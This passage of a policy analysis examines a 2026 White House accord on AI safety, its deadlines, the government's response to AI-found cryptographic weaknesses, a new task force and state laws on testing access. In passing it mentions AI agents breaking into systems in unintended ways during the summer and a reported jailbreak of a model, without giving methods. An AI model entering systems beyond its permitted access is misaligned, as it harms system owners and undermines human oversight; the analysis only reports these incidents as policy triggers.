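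Britain has tested models by agreement since its institute opened in November 2023, and three years later it still has no law that compels access. In the European Union, the AI Act was in force before its voluntary code of practice existed. Voluntary access therefore doesn't seem to become regulation unless legislators act, and they can act without a voluntary arrangement already in place.

### The White House accord of September 2026

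On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its premise is that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company agrees to:

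- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the power to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that somebody fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things;
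- name an independent committee of its board to receive the reports of both and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet to agree on standards and best practices. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two signatories could therefore hire auditors who look for different things and report them differently, which would make the companies hard to compare. GovAI found the same problem in developers' biological evaluations.

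The accord's duties are broader than the promises of 2023, which centred on testing before release. The accord also covers training and makes directors responsible for what the auditors find. The passage on unintended access probably reflects the summer's break-ins by AI agents. These had not yet happened when the June order limited its threshold to cyber capabilities that an attacker could use.

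None of the four layers gives officials a model to test. A private auditor examines the controls, and the reports go to the company's own board. A government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do still needs an access agreement. It could also use that agreement to ask for the auditor's findings, which would take the developer little extra work because the report will exist anyway.

The accord has no legal force, though the president called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). In the text that The Western Journal quotes, the signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as weighing whether to make the framework binding. That is a generous reading, because the text says only "may" and Trump has resisted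 tighter regulation because he thinks a slowdown could help Chinese firms.

An executive order signed the same day could matter more to later legislation. Besides renaming AI in government documents, it required a proposal for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. The definition would impose no duties itself, but Congress would need one before deciding which companies must hire auditors or hand over models. Developers would be wise to comment on the definition before any duties depend on it.

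### The deadlines set on 3 December

The accord contained no dates until the administration's task force on AI met the six companies on 3 December. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) lists SpaceX among them, because it owns xAI. The White House then announced several milestones, which CNA (2026) reports:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
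|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Dates make the accord easier to judge, because it is now clear when a company misses one. But the milestones are in an awkward order. The auditors may start work a month before there are standards for them to check the controls against. They could spend January helping to write the standards, but then they would partly be auditing their own work. The board committees are due to review compliance by the same day as the standards deadline, so they may have plans but very few results to discuss at their first meeting.

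The wording also varies in strength. The companies "agreed" to hire auditors and "committed" to minimum standards, but they only "will aim to" comply with the task on the board meeting. As CNA describes the five tasks, the companies have to announce only the process for internal controls. A company could hire an auditor without naming the firm or saying what the auditor may examine.

Some companies had little left to do for the first deadline, in December. Anthropic had announced Accenture and METR as outside evaluators by mid-October, and OpenAI had introduced four assessors in November. If those contracts count, meeting the deadline will bring neither company new scrutiny. The deadline would matter more for a signatory that has never let outsiders examine its controls.

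### Discoveries in cryptography

At the same meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries about encryption "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director had used those words the day before in a joint statement disclosing that AI companies had found weaknesses affecting some cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies did not identify the affected systems.

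Anthropic had published two sets of results of its own. On 28 July its researchers reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped them find better attacks on two algorithms. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Mythos Preview had earlier found programming errors in encryption software, which a patch can fix. A flaw in an algorithm is more serious because every correct copy of the software has it.

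The second set of results appeared the same week as the joint statement. It concerned ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The US government chose both to replace older methods that a large quantum computer could break. Their security depends on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, being hard to solve. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic's method weakens the mathematics behind the two standards without breaking either in practice. The company is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

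The government's warning probably concerned something other than this research, although Otto presents it as a response. A US official said that the NSA was warning about a different discovery, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried as Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not name the companies that had made it. This account fits *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), which reports that the NSA referred to several companies and that its new guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. The agency would be unlikely to have told operators to hurry towards those standards if its main worry had been Anthropic's result, which weakens them.

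The other discovery remains secret. The NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved methods, including some that secure websites and sign software, but it did not claim that anyone had broken them. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

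The American system doesn't need a new capability threshold for code-breaking. The June order covers cyber capabilities in general, and the NSA, which designates the models, is also the government's code-breaking agency, so its classified benchmark probably covers the subject. The talks are new in that the companies gave the government findings their models had already produced. CAISI's published agreements cover access to models but don't require companies to report what the models discover.

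A 30-day review also works poorly for cryptography. A software maker can often repair a flaw within weeks, but replacing an encryption method means changing equipment and programs across thousands of organisations. Federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move even their most important systems to quantum-resistant methods under a June 2026 executive order, according to Matishak and Martin. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can, and later upgrades won't protect the data they have copied. A government therefore gains more from early notice of a discovery than from a month of access to the model that made it.

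The discoveries also brought other companies into the talks. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* lists eight that backed the government's guidance, including Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle, none of which signed the September accord. They run or supply much of the encryption that would need replacing. An agreement about a capability may have to include both the companies that build the models and those that can repair the damage.

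Giving such a discovery only to the NSA is risky because the agency also intercepts foreign communications and might prefer to leave a weakness unfixed. Anthropic reduced this risk by showing its lattice results to outside cryptographers as well as the government before publishing them. An agreement could require wider disclosure by setting a deadline for sharing the finding with NIST, which sets federal encryption standards, and the makers of the affected products. Officials could ask for more time but would have to give a reason.

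### The task force led by Jay Clayton

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. According to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, Clayton works with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Its report is due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. That is the day after the accord's second deadline, so the report could include evidence on whether the companies kept their promises.

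Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry. From 2017 to 2020 he headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions in that time, according to his official biography, cited in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* He knows from that job how a regulator relies on private auditors. The accord sets up a similar arrangement, but in finance the law requires the audit and punishes those who falsify it.

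His public statements don't suggest that he wants new rules. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he rejected a pause on advanced models in a television interview and argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI. The task force's charter also warns against overregulation. He compared AI with aviation, saying the country had promoted both the industry and safety. That comparison may not reassure developers, because American regulators must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers.

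Existing law could still give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned might face a case. Anthropic's shares trade on the Nasdaq, so false statements to investors about its controls would carry a similar risk. These laws would penalize a company for lying about its safety work, but they wouldn't require it to do safety work.

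The membership could affect access more directly. Outlook India cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, and their chief now coordinates the government's policy on AI. CAISI, which has the testing agreements, is not among the named members. Michael represents a department that still treats Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A developer that agreed to testing by a measurement agency could find officials from the intelligence agencies and the armed forces directing the work. Its agreement should therefore require the developer's consent before a different agency takes over the testing.

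Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Those groups did not help draft the June framework. They may ask about harms to children or patients, which the cyber threshold does not cover.

### State laws and CAISI's missing statute

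American states have made some of these duties binding, mainly those to disclose and report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Its duties are similar to those of California's SB 53 and apply from 1 January 2027, and it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires a developer to give the state a model to test.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily published their own safety policies by the end of 2023, before California required large developers to do so. Companies that already publish such policies lose little when the law requires it, and they gain if their rivals have to do the same. Giving the government access is a greater burden, because the developer has to trust officials with an unreleased product. That may explain why legislators have been slower to require it.

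Auditing laws fall between disclosure requirements and government access. An auditor may see far more than the public does, but the government may get only a report, or only confirmation that an audit took place. A negotiator reading Illinois's SB 315 or the auditing laws that California adopted in 2026 should check who examines the model and who receives the results. Unless the law gives officials a right to examine the model, they will still need the developer's consent. The European Commission, by contrast, has the power to evaluate models itself.

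The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework for AI, which had not become law by July. By May, Congress had passed none of the bills that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis. Such a bill could establish the centre, protect its budget and let it publish without permission from political staff. It could also entitle the centre to demand models. A bill that left out this power would make CAISI a more reliable partner without compelling any developer to deal with it, so companies might well support such a bill. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which provides for audits and security testing, was still before Congress in August.

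Congress could also override state laws with a weaker federal standard. So a developer that wants stable terms and an official who wants lasting access both have a reason to put the important duties in the agreement itself.

### How much the setbacks count against the claim

The cut from 90 days to 30 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the longer period appeared only in a draft and officials lost no existing right. But it does show that the industry could shorten a review before the president signed the order, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each step is longer than the last.

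The withdrawal of the export controls is more ambiguous. Commerce dropped the licence requirement but kept the power to restore it, and it gained promises from Anthropic in return. The government's influence over the company grew even though the formal rule disappeared, so the end of the controls did not restore the position before June. A count of laws alone would miss this change.

CAISI's lack of statutory authority is the strongest evidence against the claim that routine testing naturally leads to regulation. More than two years after its first agreements, the centre still depended on the Commerce Secretary's support and the companies' consent. If the claim were true, the testing body would be the part of the system most likely to have gained legal authority.

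Incidents explain the pattern better than steady progression does. Claude Mythos Preview came before the June order, and a reported jailbreak led to the export controls. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents came before the accord, which has a clause on unintended access. Officials responded to each incident with whatever policy tool was available, and each response lasted only as long as the political interest did. On this view, a negotiator should expect long quiet periods broken by sudden demands, and should agree on emergency terms during a quiet one.

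### Licensing by stealth or promises without force

Some critics, including the Center for American Progress, argue that the voluntary system is already a licensing system that nobody voted for. Officials approved the recipients of GPT-5.6 one by one, and Anthropic kept discussing with the government who could have Mythos 5 after the model's licence requirement had ended. Both cases concern early or restricted access, so neither shows that a developer needs permission to sell to the public.

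The evidence would be stronger if a developer declined a review, released its model and then received a licence letter or lost a contract for no other apparent reason. It would also be stronger if reviews regularly ran past 30 days while the companies held back their models, or if officials made the accord's audits a condition of release. The fear would be less credible if a company released a leading model without a review and suffered no penalty, or if officials published the framework and it contained no power to delay releases.

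Other critics fear that the promises will change nothing. The deadlines will test this soon. If a signatory has no auditor on 1 January and the White House doesn't object, the accord has little force even as a moral commitment. Late or vague standards in February would also be a bad sign, as would barring auditors from publishing anything. The fear would look exaggerated if an auditor reported a serious weakness and the company delayed a product to fix it. Hiring an auditor wouldn't show this, because the company could ignore the findings.

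Both groups could be right. Without written rules, officials can be strict with a company they distrust and lenient with one they like, so Anthropic could face an unwritten licensing requirement while another signatory ignores the accord. Comparing how officials treat two companies with similar findings would therefore reveal more than counting promises or penalties.

An agreement can guard against both dangers. A developer could ask for a statement that declining a voluntary review won't by itself lead to a licence requirement, and for any new duty to apply equally to its competitors. A government could ask for tasks with deadlines, a public notice when the developer misses one, and a right to see the auditor's report. Both could agree that the terms expire after two years unless they renew them. Developers would know that a concession wasn't permanent, and officials would have to show by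 then that the access had been useful.
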